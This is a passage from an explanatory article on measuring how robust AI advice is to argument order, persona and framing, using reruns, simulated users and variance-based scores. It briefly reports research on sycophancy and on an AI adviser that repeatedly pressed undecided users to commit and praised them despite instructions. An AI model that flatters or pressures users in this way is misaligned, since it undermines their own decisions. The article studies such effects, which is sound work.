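Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the variation. On the controversial choices, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer, in one case 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. However, 30 of the 82 people who signed up completed less than half of the choices and were not in the analysis. Those who remained may have been unusually conscientious, in which case ordinary people vary more.

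Some of the variation may be real change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely their models matched. The trend was weak, but chance alone would not produce a trend. Many participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, but the choices alone can't show whether they had worked out what mattered to them or were getting tired.

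A third round of questions helps to show whether a change of mind was considered, because a considered change should last. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rate them again about a week later with the characters' names changed. According to their blog post, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), an average of 49% of ratings moved at least slightly, and 14% of the time people gave up a judgement or adopted a new one. When the same people returned for a third round, these changes tended not to persist. The researchers found no evidence that people had often changed their minds because of reasons or reflection.

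### Giving the same person both paths

In a *crossover* design, each person takes both paths, with a gap between them. Half start with one path and half with the other, so the tester can check whether the second conversation works differently from the first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up includes, in effect, a crossover with almost no gap. Each participant answered two problems in a row about choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, one worded in terms of deaths and the other in terms of lives saved. One problem involved a disease and the other a nuclear accident. On the first problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers. On the second problem, answers to both wordings moved closer to an even split. Anyone who looked only at the second answers would have underestimated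 the effect of the wording, even though the story had changed.

A longer gap between the two conversations weakens Ines's memory of the first but leaves more time for her circumstances to change. If her father falls again in the meantime, her new decision may have nothing to do with the order of the arguments. Changing the names and rearranging the screen can disguise a repeated choice between strangers who need a kidney, but Ines will recognise a repeated decision about her own father.

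A control group that takes the same path twice, with the same gap between runs, corrects for chance and for whatever happens to people in the meantime. As with exact repeats for language models, the tester subtracts the control group's rate of changed decisions from the rate among people who switched paths. But the difference will still be too low if people stick to their first answer to be consistent.

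A tester could study Ines herself by giving her twenty dilemmas about work and family, none of them her own, and randomising the order of the arguments in each. She would never face the same question twice. With so few dilemmas, the test would detect only a large effect, and it would show how easily order sways her in general, not whether it swayed her about this job.

### Experiments on reflection with AI

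Rating a boxcar puzzle is very different from talking to an adviser. Several experiments come closer to such a conversation by randomly varying the help people receive while they think.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans who were about to discuss a public policy in groups of three. One of the policies was a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

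After this stage, 30.1% of the chatbot group had changed their position on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of the writing group and 17.4% of the video group. The video group serves as a baseline because it had heard nothing new about the policy, so the chatbot conversation accounts for perhaps 13 of the 30 percentage points.

By the end of the group discussion, the difference had disappeared. People in all three groups had moved about equally far from where they started (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), and the direction of change did not differ between groups. The chatbot seems to have made changes happen earlier that the discussion would have caused anyway. So a tester who records the endpoint too early may find path dependence that would soon have disappeared. But someone who decides alone after the chat never has the discussion that removed the difference here. The averages could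 also hide differences in where individuals ended up.

A delayed follow-up shows whether a difference lasts. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In the first, an AI asked people to set out the arguments for their own position on gun regulation related to mental health. This moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing or AI help with managing emotions or correcting grammar did. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification. It compared the AI dialogue only with grammar correction, and again found that extreme positions became more moderate. A month later, only some of the effects remained. Participants felt equally in control whichever kind of help they had received, so Ines's feeling that a decision was her own would be a poor guide to how much the conversation had influenced it.

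An AI's persona has had less visible effects on what people decide. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026), 217 students discussed in groups of three whom a self-driving car should protect. Some groups had three students, and others had two students and a supportive or contrarian AI posing as a person. The AI changed how the students argued. With a supportive AI, for example, they more often gave reasons for their claims and acknowledged exceptions. But their final choices depended mainly on their initial views. With only 58 students in the supportive condition and 66 in the contrarian one, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

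Long conversations give an adviser more opportunities to influence someone and make it harder to tell which ones mattered. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined transcripts from a trial in which young adults thought about their careers over four days, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to GPT-4o ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful.

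The researchers coded all 17,930 turns to find out why. The number of times the AI asked someone to settle on an option mattered. The survey asked for each decision once, whereas the AI usually asked again if the person hesitated. Just over half of those second requests produced a decision, and people worded these decisions less firmly than any others. The people the AI asked most often were the most doubtful at the end, even after the researchers allowed for how doubtful they had been at the start. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of requests went with an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in doubt. The AI also praised people in about half of its turns, despite instructions not to be overly agreeable, but people who received more praise did no worse.

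Nepal and colleagues call pressure the best-supported explanation but do not call it a proven cause, which seems right. The trial randomised whether people talked to the AI, but not how often it pressed them. An undecided person gets more requests because they are undecided, and may well stay doubtful for the same reason. This association was also the only one of 32 to survive a correction for multiple testing. In the smaller study, it was in the same direction but not significant, and nothing in the conversations predicted how people felt a month later. A tester could settle the question by randomising the requests, so that the adviser accepts "I don't know yet" from half of the people and asks the other half again.

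The audit also shows that changing an AI's instructions may not change its persona. The larger study's instructions asked for gently challenging questions and the smaller study's did not mention them, but in both studies the AI challenged people in about 1% of its turns. A tester who compared these two "personas" without reading the transcripts might conclude that people don't care whether an adviser challenges them, even though hardly anyone had a challenging adviser. Owen's test avoids this problem by scripting the remarks.

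### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

The order of the arguments should matter less to someone who simply adopts the adviser's conclusion. In a 2023 experiment, Krügel and colleagues found that people shifted their judgements about sacrificial dilemmas towards advice a chatbot had written beforehand. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied why such shifts happen, using everyday choices between self-interest and helping others.

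In the first study, participants read advice from a language model under a label that attributed it either to an AI or to a human philosopher. They rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive. In the second, participants first used a model that gave either sensible or irrelevant advice, and its earlier performance made no difference to how persuasive it was later. In the third, the model backed up its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than without any, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

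Landes and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to the AI as long as an answer seems good enough. The third result could have another explanation, because people can often think of the good reasons themselves when deciding whether to pick up someone else's litter. Ines and Owen have more at stake, so they would probably examine the reasons more closely.

If deference is common, though, the tests on language models are stronger evidence about people. An adviser that favours whichever argument came last will pass that tendency on to anyone who accepts its recommendation. A tester can find out how much of the effect comes from deference by having the adviser give a recommendation in half of the conversations and only the arguments in the rest. Asking people what they think before they hear any advice would also help, since the tester could then see who changed their mind.

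### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A simulated Owen can start every run afresh, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. But the simulation is useful only if its answers depend on the path roughly as a real person's do, and related research gives some reasons to doubt that they do.

One problem with simulating a person is that models misjudge when people are torn. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models' choices about kidney allocation with people's. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) brought the models' choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, but still in the wrong cases. If a simulated Owen is certain where the real one would hesitate, the order of the arguments can have little effect on him.

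Models are also worst at imitating the people for whom this test matters most. Keswani and colleagues trained simple models on some of each participant's choices and used them to predict the rest. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady participants than for the steadiest. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict someone who gives different answers to the same question. Even so, a good average score can hide poor imitation of people like Owen, who are close to undecided.

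A simulated user can exaggerate or hide path dependence even if he responds to each argument exactly as people do. Suppose, for example, that a score of 50 or more out of 100 means leaving work, and that whichever side is argued last pulls the score 3 points in its direction.

| Who hears the arguments | Score without any effect of order | Share whose decision depends on the order |
|---|---|---|
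| Simulated Owen, undecided profile | Always 50 | 100% |
| Simulated Owen, profile of a devoted son | Always 70 | 0% |
| Real people in Owen's position | Spread evenly from 20 to 80 | 10% |

The undecided Owen scores 53 or 47 and changes his decision every time, while the devoted son scores 73 or 67 and never does. Among the real people, only those between 47 and 53 are close enough to the line to change their decision, a 6-point band in a range of 60. The score shifts by 6 points in all three rows, so the tester should compare average scores as well as decisions. The tester should also use many profiles that are as varied as the people they represent.

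A simulated user may also respond to the arguments differently from a person. A language model playing the user may give too much weight to whatever came last, as the advisers in Tennant and colleagues' study did. It may also stick too closely to its role. A model told to be a devoted son may resist every argument for keeping the job, whereas a real son might be relieved to hear one.

To check whether simulated users respond as real people do, the tester can put real people through the same script. The tester randomly assigns them to the same orders, framings, personas and information sets, then checks whether each factor shifts their answers in the same direction as the simulated users' answers and by about as much. For example, the accounts from former carers should shift both groups' answers. Both groups' answers should also vary by similar amounts when the conditions stay the same. If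 simulated users give the same answer on 98% of repeats but real people do so on only 80%, the simulation will make a small effect of order look far more dependable than it is. The tester should decide in advance how close the match must be, and hold back some questions so that nobody can adjust the simulated users until they fit.

Suitable participants are hard to choose. A volunteer who reads Owen's profile and imagines being him is a kind of simulated user. People who are actually deciding whether to care for a parent would provide better evidence, but their circumstances differ, and for some of them the order of the arguments could affect a decision they have to live with. The tester would need to tell them about this risk beforehand and show everyone the full set of arguments before they act.

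Even without such a check, simulated users are useful for deciding what to test on people. They can run through thousands of orders in a day, and if one combination stands out, such as a challenging adviser who starts with the mother's illness, the tester can test that combination on the few volunteers available.

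## How are reruns turned into a robustness score?

Owen's 80 runs give 80 answers about whether he should leave his job to care for his mother. A *robustness score* is one or more numbers summarising how consistent those answers were across the tested paths. There are several ways to calculate it, and the choice can affect whether the same runs look steady or erratic.

The differences are easiest to see with invented rates that the tester knows exactly. Suppose 60% of all runs end in "leave". The rate is 80% when the arguments for leaving come last and 40% when they come first. The supportive persona raises the rate by 10 points and the challenging one lowers it by 10. Describing the facts about leaving as gains raises it by 5 points, and describing them as losses lowers it by 5. The accounts from former carers don't affect the rate. The factors don't interact, so their effects add up.

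| Persona and framing | Arguments for leaving last | Arguments for leaving first |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive, gains | 95% | 55% |
| Supportive, losses | 85% | 45% |
| Challenging, gains | 75% | 35% |
| Challenging, losses | 65% | 25% |

Each rate holds in two of the sixteen cells, one with the carers' accounts and one without.

### Counting conclusions

The simplest measure is the share of runs that reach each conclusion. If $n_k$ of $N$ runs end in conclusion $k$, its share is

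$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

For Owen this is 60% "leave" and 40% "stay". But the same 60% would result if every cell had a 60% rate of "leave", so that the path made no difference, or if six paths in ten always led to "leave" and the other four never did.

Reporting only the majority conclusion hides even more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two AI models that judge which of two responses is better. Each model judged ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions. The majority verdict changed with the instruction in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because a question near an even split can easily produce a different majority in a second batch of 20. In Owen's case, moving the arguments for leaving from last to first has a real effect, turning a majority for leaving into a majority for staying in three of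 the four rows of the table.

### Comparing matched pairs

The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs of runs that end in opposite conclusions. If one path leads to "leave" with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the two runs disagree with probability

$$F = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

For an exact repeat, $p$ and $q$ are equal, so this becomes $2p(1-p)$. Averaged over Owen's cells, exact repeats disagree 37.5% of the time. Pairs that differ only in order disagree 53.5% of the time, which is 16 points more. With two possible conclusions, this excess always equals the squared difference between the two rates, $(p-q)^2$, which here is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

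| What differs between the two runs | Gap in the rate of "leave" | Flip rate | Excess over exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 37.5% | – |
| Information set | 0 points | 37.5% | 0 points |
| Framing | 10 points | 38.5% | 1 point |
| Persona | 20 points | 41.5% | 4 points |
| Order | 40 points | 53.5% | 16 points |

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses the same correction. With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$.

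The excess is easy to misread because it is squared. An excess of 16 points doesn't mean that order matters in 16% of runs, and an excess of one point for framing sounds negligible even though the wording moves the rate by ten points. In 46.75% of the pairs that differ in order, Owen leaves when the arguments for leaving come last and stays when they come first. In 6.75% he does the opposite, and the difference between these two figures is the 40-point gap.

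Random variation between runs also shrinks the excess. *JudgeSense* points out that judges that vary a lot on exact repeats will seem less sensitive to wording. Suppose every run of Owen's test gave the likelier answer for its cell. Exact repeats would then never disagree, while changing the order would flip 75% of pairs. The adviser would still favour the same answer in each cell, but the excess would be 75 points instead of 16. Two flip rates are therefore comparable only if exact repeats disagree about equally often in both tests.

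Some studies also define the flip rate differently. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests AI models on yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if at least one rewording changes the answer. On 500 of the questions, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the share of all answer pairs that disagreed, and both measures ranked the models in the same order. This suggests that either measure can be used to compare models that face the same rewordings. But flip rates defined this way aren't comparable between tests that use different numbers of rewordings, because more rewordings mean more chances of a flip. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of changing the answer, a question with ten rewordings would have about a 40% chance of counting as flipped.

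### Splitting the variance

Flip rates compare two paths at a time. *Variance decomposition* takes all the runs together and divides their variation into a part that comes from the path and a part that comes from chance. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run ends in "leave" and 0 if it ends in "stay", and let $m$ be the rate of "leave" in the run's cell. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(m) + \mathbb{E}[m(1-m)]$$

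The total variance, $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, equals the variance between cells plus the average variance within them. The variance between cells is the sum of the squared shifts, $0.20^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0525$. The remaining 0.1875 is the average variance within cells, which is due to chance.

So the path accounts for 22% of the variance and chance for 78%. Subtracting the path's share from 100% would make Owen's conclusion "78% robust", which would be absurd, because a change of order can halve the rate of "leave". The score is high only because single yes-or-no answers vary so much by chance, even on the same path.

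### Which factor is responsible?

*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance among the factors. Here they apply to the cell rates, so that chance drops out. If $X_i$ is the level of factor $i$ and $X_{\sim i}$ stands for the levels of all the other factors, the *first-order index* and the *total index* are

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[m \mid X_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(m)} \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[m \mid X_{\sim i}])}{\operatorname{Var}(m)}$$

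To find the first-order index for order, the tester averages the rates over the other factors, which gives 80% and 40% for the two orders. The variance of those two averages is 0.04, or 76% of the between-cell variance of 0.0525. The total index is the share of variance that the other factors together would leave unexplained. It includes any interactions that involve order, so the two indices are equal when there are no such interactions.

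| Factor | Variance | Share of the variance between cells | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.0400 | 76% | 17% |
| Persona | 0.0100 | 19% | 4% |
| Framing | 0.0025 | 5% | 1% |
| Information set | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 0.0525 | 100% | 22% |

The last two columns rank the factors identically but measure different things. In *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, Zhu and Sudret (2020) explain this difference for simulations with built-in randomness. Owen needs the share of the total variance to know how well he could predict a single conversation from its path, and the share between cells to know which feature of the path moves the odds most. On its own, "order accounts for 76%" could easily mislead him, because order would account for the same 76% if every shift were a tenth as large.

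The first-order and total indices differ when factors interact. Suppose the rate of "leave" is 80% when a supportive adviser puts the arguments for leaving last or a challenging one puts them first, and 40% otherwise. Averaged over personas, both orders give 60%, so the first-order index for order is zero. Its total index is 100%, because changing the order always moves the rate by 40 points, up or down depending on the persona. Comparing the number of flips in each direction would not reveal this effect either, since they would balance out, but the excess flip rate would still be 16 points.

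For any factor with two levels, the average excess flip rate divided by four equals the variance that the total index measures. In Owen's original example, $0.16/4 = 0.04$. A tester who has matched pairs and exact repeats can therefore calculate the total index without estimating the rate in every cell.

Both indices can miss a factor that changes only how much the answers vary. In an example from Zhu and Sudret, one input has no effect on the average output but causes all the differences in its spread. Owen's 0-to-100 scores might average 60 with either persona, but range from 20 to 100 with the challenging one and from 50 to 70 with the supportive one. The tester should therefore compare the spread of the scores as well as their average.

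### What 80 runs can detect

Real testers have to estimate the rates. With 40 runs in each order, the margin of error for the difference between the orders is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1475}{40}+\frac{0.2275}{40}} \approx 0.19$$

where 0.1475 and 0.2275 are the average chance variances in the two halves of the design. If the true difference is 40 points, the estimate will usually fall between 21 and 59. That is enough to establish that order matters, but too imprecise to tell a moderate effect from an enormous one. The same margin of 19 points applies to the other factors, so 80 runs would detect the 20-point gap between personas only slightly more than half the time, and would usually miss the 10-point effect of framing. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 1,150 runs.

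Chance also makes the path look more important than it is. *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output* (2018) warns that even moderate noise leads to overestimated indices, especially total ones. With only five runs per cell, the observed cell rates differ partly by chance, which would raise the variance between cells from 0.0525 to about 0.088 on average. The information set, which has no effect, would appear to have a total index of roughly 21%. The tester can correct for this by estimating the variance due to chance from the exact repeats and subtracting it.

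Even if all 80 runs agreed, the dissent rate on the tested paths could plausibly be as high as 3.7%. If runs are independent and each dissents with probability $d$, the probability of seeing no dissent is $(1-d)^{80}$, which falls to 5% when $d$ is 3.7%. By the same calculation, if all five runs in a single cell agreed, the dissent rate there could be as high as 45%.

More runs on the same path don't help with any of this. A thousand runs with the arguments for leaving last would put the rate at 80%, give or take about 2.5 points, and the data would contain no sign that the other order gives 40%. Messing found a similar effect when simulating evaluations with a single AI judge and a single prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that one setup. He advises readers to treat intervals based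 only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

### A coefficient for comparing people

The *generalisability coefficient* comes from educational testing, where examiners want to know whether a pupil's mark would have been similar with other examiners or questions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to ratings by language models. The tester must first choose an *object of measurement*, meaning what they want to tell apart using the scores. Owen's 80 runs have none, because they concern only one person. The coefficient becomes useful when the tester puts many people, or many profiles, through the same paths.

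It comes in two versions:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rank}}} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rank}} + \sigma^2_{\text{level}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{people}}$ is the genuine variation between people, $\sigma^2_{\text{rank}}$ is the variance from errors that can change people's ranking, and $\sigma^2_{\text{level}}$ is the variance from errors that move everyone's scores up or down together. $G$ is the generalisability coefficient and $\Phi$ is the dependability coefficient.

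Suppose people's average scores for leaving work have a variance of 200, the order of the arguments shifts everyone's score up or down by 10 points (a variance of 100), and chance adds a variance of 100 to each run. If everyone has one run in the same order, $G$ is $200/300 = 0.67$ and $\Phi$ is $200/400 = 0.50$. Ten runs each in that order would raise $G$ to 0.95 but $\Phi$ only to 0.65. Two runs each, one in each order, would raise $\Phi$ to 0.80 because the two shifts cancel out.

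For advice, $\Phi$ is usually the right version. Owen needs to know whether he leans towards leaving or staying, not whether he is more inclined to leave than most people, and a shift that affects everyone equally can still move him from one to the other.

Kishore works through a simulated example in which language models rate 120 emails asking a professor for more time. Repeated runs of a single setup agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93. Once different wordings and models counted as sources of error, $G$ for a single rating was 0.74 and $\Phi$ was 0.67. Five repeats raised $G$ only to 0.78, whereas four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. A bias shared by all the runs would also raise the coefficient, so a high value doesn't prove accuracy.

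### The shares depend on the task

Recent studies show that the shares of variance due to chance and to wording vary greatly, even when the models and prompts stay the same. Chance won't always account for about 78%, as it does in Owen's invented case, and wording sometimes matters a lot.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model and measured how original the ideas were and how many there were.

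| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Particular pairings of prompt and model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

So the same answers support opposite conclusions about whether prompts matter, depending on what the researcher measures. Owen's test could also give different shares for the yes-or-no decision and the 0-to-100 score.

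Measures that sound mechanical can be less reliable than subjective ones. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company conference calls on 13 measures. Real differences between calls, on which the models agreed, accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment, 13% in integrity and only 4% in the number of specific terms divided by the total number of words. The models counted different things as specific, and some were badly wrong about the length of the text. Substituting the true word count raised the correlation between their rankings from 0.23 to 0.47.

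Averaging across all seven models made the rankings fairly reliable, but the scores themselves were less reliable. Ten of the 13 measures reached a $G$ of 0.80, but only five reached a $\Phi$ of 0.80. For integrity, $G$ was 0.76 and $\Phi$ was 0.51.

Benchmarks with right answers vary as well. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to the questions in popular tests. They split the variance in correctness into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to the changes:

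$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]) + \mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The second part, as a share of the total, is their *brittleness score*. It was around half for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also exceeded half on two general knowledge and science tests, MMLU and GPQA, while the difficulty of the questions dominated on four others.

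These scores are upper bounds, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from chance. With one run per cell, the same calculation on Owen's question would attribute all of the 0.24 to the path, when the path's true contribution is 0.0525. Chance variation can be large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when researchers compare two models on a benchmark, variation in the models' own answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions.

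Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also recommend this kind of decomposition as context for benchmark results in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. None of these tasks is much like deciding whether to care for a parent, so a tester would have to estimate the shares again for that question and that adviser.

### A score belongs to the range tested

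If the tester shuffled Owen's eight arguments at random, each of the two patterns in his design would come up only once in 70 shuffles on average. The score depends heavily on the results from the other 68 patterns.

Perhaps only the final argument matters, so the rate is 80% when it favours leaving and 40% when it favours staying. Half of all shuffles end each way, so order would still contribute a variance of 0.04, or 76% of the variance between paths. Or perhaps order matters only when the last four arguments all favour the same side, and every other order gives a rate of 60%. Order would then contribute about 0.001 across all shuffles, and its share would fall to 8%. Both possibilities fit Owen's 80 runs perfectly, so the 76% is correct for the two orders tested but may not hold for orders in general.

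Narrowing the range of conditions tested can make a conclusion look more stable even when the adviser hasn't changed. If the tester always put the arguments for leaving last, 80% of runs would end in "leave", the variance between cells would fall from 0.0525 to 0.0125, and persona would become the dominant factor, with an index of 80%.

A single extra variant can have an even larger effect. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, four prompt wordings together explained only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before giving one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the required answer format. That seems right, but a developer whose real prompts omit the instruction would need the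 70% figure.

Messing's 2.7% and *Brittlebench*'s figure of more than half concern the same benchmark, but they don't contradict each other. The studies used different models and altered the prompts in different ways. They also broke down different quantities. Messing looked at the average over many questions, where much of the variation in individual answers cancels out.

The results from Haase and colleagues depend on their choice of prompts in the same way. Some of the ten prompts asked for originality, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Four others made minor changes to the phrasing, formatting, order or spelling, and produced about the same originality as the basic prompt. If the researchers had tested only those four, the 36.4% would presumably have been far smaller.

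The range of reruns should also include different wordings of the question. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) put ten survey questions about values to 12 models and compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases. An early version of one question, which asked about "the role of God", was the least reliable of the ten, with a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45. Restoring the survey's original wording, which asks how important God is, lowered the ratio to 0.95.

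A wider range is not always better. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide error, while paraphrases that change the task inflate it. A narrow range is also legitimate if the claim is equally narrow. In the email example, $G$ for the same twelve ratings rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the claim covers only the three models used.

### Rigidity earns a perfect score

An adviser that always tells people to keep their job looks perfectly robust by these measures. Its flip rate is zero, and its Sobol indices are undefined because its advice has no variance to divide up.

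Refusals cause a similar problem. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Counting those refusals as identical answers would have made the model look perfectly reliable on two of the survey's most contested questions, so the researchers left them out. Anyone testing advisers should report separately how often a run ends without a conclusion.

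The remedy for rigidity is to score responsiveness too. The simplest measure is the change in the rate of "leave" when the adviser adds relevant information:

$$R = m_{\text{without}} - m_{\text{with}}$$

Owen's tester expected the carers' accounts to make him less inclined to leave, so $R$ should be positive, but it is zero. The 0% for the information set may be the most worrying figure in the table of Sobol indices, although it could be mistaken for another sign of stability. All of the systematic variation in Owen's decision comes from order, persona and framing, which the tester expected not to matter, and none comes from the accounts.

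The zero may not be a sign of a fault, because Owen may already have expected what the accounts describe, or they may have lowered his 0-to-100 score without taking it below 50. Further runs in which Owen is told that the doctor has discovered his mother will soon recover would help to settle this. If the rate of "leave" falls from 60% to nearly zero, the accounts were probably too weak. If it stays at 60%, the simulated Owen is ignoring what he hears.

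A score that mixes relevant and irrelevant factors can be nearly the same for a good adviser and a bad one. For a hypothetical second adviser, persona and framing have no effect, order shifts the rate by 6 points either way, and the carers' accounts shift it by 22. The variance between its cells is $0.06^2 + 0.22^2 = 0.052$, almost identical to the first adviser's 0.0525, and in both cases the path explains 22% of the total variance. But the second adviser's variation is mostly a response to evidence, while the first's is mostly a response to the order in which the evidence arrived.

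### One number or a profile?

A single number is useful because a company that tests hundreds of versions of an adviser needs a way to rank them, and a regulator needs something to set a threshold on. A long list of figures also makes it easier to emphasise whichever ones look best.

An overall score can combine behaviours that are barely related. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges in which a user pushed back against a model's answer, using a copy without the pushback as a control. The ranking of 11 models under pushback that asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking under pushback that merely challenged them. A plain flip rate also doesn't distinguish between correcting a mistake and abandoning a right answer. Huang and Zhang therefore report a profile for each model. Rankings can also depend on the test conditions.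 In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompts altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases.

An average across models can also hide one model's inconsistency. On the question about homosexuality, the typical model in Nguyen and Ahmad's study was fairly consistent, partly because several models always gave the highest possible rating. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its baseline under 25 of the 29 other prompts.

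A profile for Owen needs only a few entries, as long as each covers something that the others miss.

| Entry | Owen's result | Why the tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each conclusion | 60% leave, 40% stay | Shows how close the decision is overall |
| Disagreement between exact repeats | 37.5% | Shows how much a single conversation depends on luck |
| Largest shift from a factor that should not matter | 40 points, from order | Identifies the main weakness in a unit that doesn't depend on the other factors |
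| Lowest and highest rates in any cell | 25% and 95% | Reveals combinations that an average hides |
| Shift from relevant information | 0 points, where the tester expected a fall | Catches an adviser that ignores evidence |
| Range tested | Two orders, one wording per framing, two personas, one set of accounts | Limits what the other entries can support |

With real data, each estimate would also need a margin of error. The lowest and highest rates need particular care because, with five runs per cell, they are partly due to chance.

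If someone insists on a single figure, the largest shift caused by an irrelevant factor is probably the best choice. It is measured in percentage points, so it doesn't shrink when another factor is worse, and improving it requires fixing the adviser's greatest weakness. It should count only for advisers that also pass a test of responsiveness, since otherwise an adviser could top the ranking by giving everyone the same answer. The tester should register both the figure and the pass mark in advance.

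## What should the user be told about robustness?

The six-line profile of Owen's runs suits a tester, but Owen has just spent half an hour talking about his mother and needs something he can read quickly without misunderstanding it. The obvious sentence, "60% of runs favoured leaving", is easy to misread in two ways.

Owen may misread the 60% as the chance that leaving is the right choice. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain can check over many days whether it rained on 60% of them, but nobody can check Owen's figure that way. His figure also depends partly on the tester's mix of paths. If the arguments for leaving had come last in three quarters of the runs instead of half, the figure would have been 70%.

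Or he may treat the runs as 80 advisers who voted 48 to 32 for leaving. Suppose leaving and staying start out equally likely to be right, and each of 80 independent advisers has a 60% chance of picking the right one. A 48–32 vote would then make the odds more than 600 to 1 in favour of leaving. Owen's runs are much weaker evidence, because the same language model played him in all of them and any bias it has affects every run.

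Some people trust an AI answer more when it is repeated. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science and showed them up to three passages from the same chatbot. One participant was confident that it was Germany "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages", but the correct answer was the United Kingdom.

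### Three reports for Owen

The shortest report is a single score:

> The robustness of this conclusion is 60 out of 100.

The score here is 100 minus the largest shift caused by a factor that should not matter. For Owen, that factor is order, which caused a shift of 40 points, so his score is 60. He can learn from it in seconds that something irrelevant made a sizeable difference, but not what it was or what he could do about it. By coincidence, 60% of the runs also ended in "leave", so he could easily mistake the score for support for leaving.

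A computed score may also differ from what users mean by consistency. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, compared existing measures with the judgements of 2,976 people and typically found a poor match. Suppose the simulated Owen leaves work in one run because he wants to be with his mother, and in another because he is sick of his job. The score counts the two runs as agreeing, but the real Owen might not.

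A second report gives the shares and the factor that moved them most:

> A simulated version of you went through this decision 80 times and chose to leave work in 60% of runs. The order of the arguments mattered most. The simulated version chose to leave in 80% of runs when the arguments for leaving came last, and in 40% when they came first.

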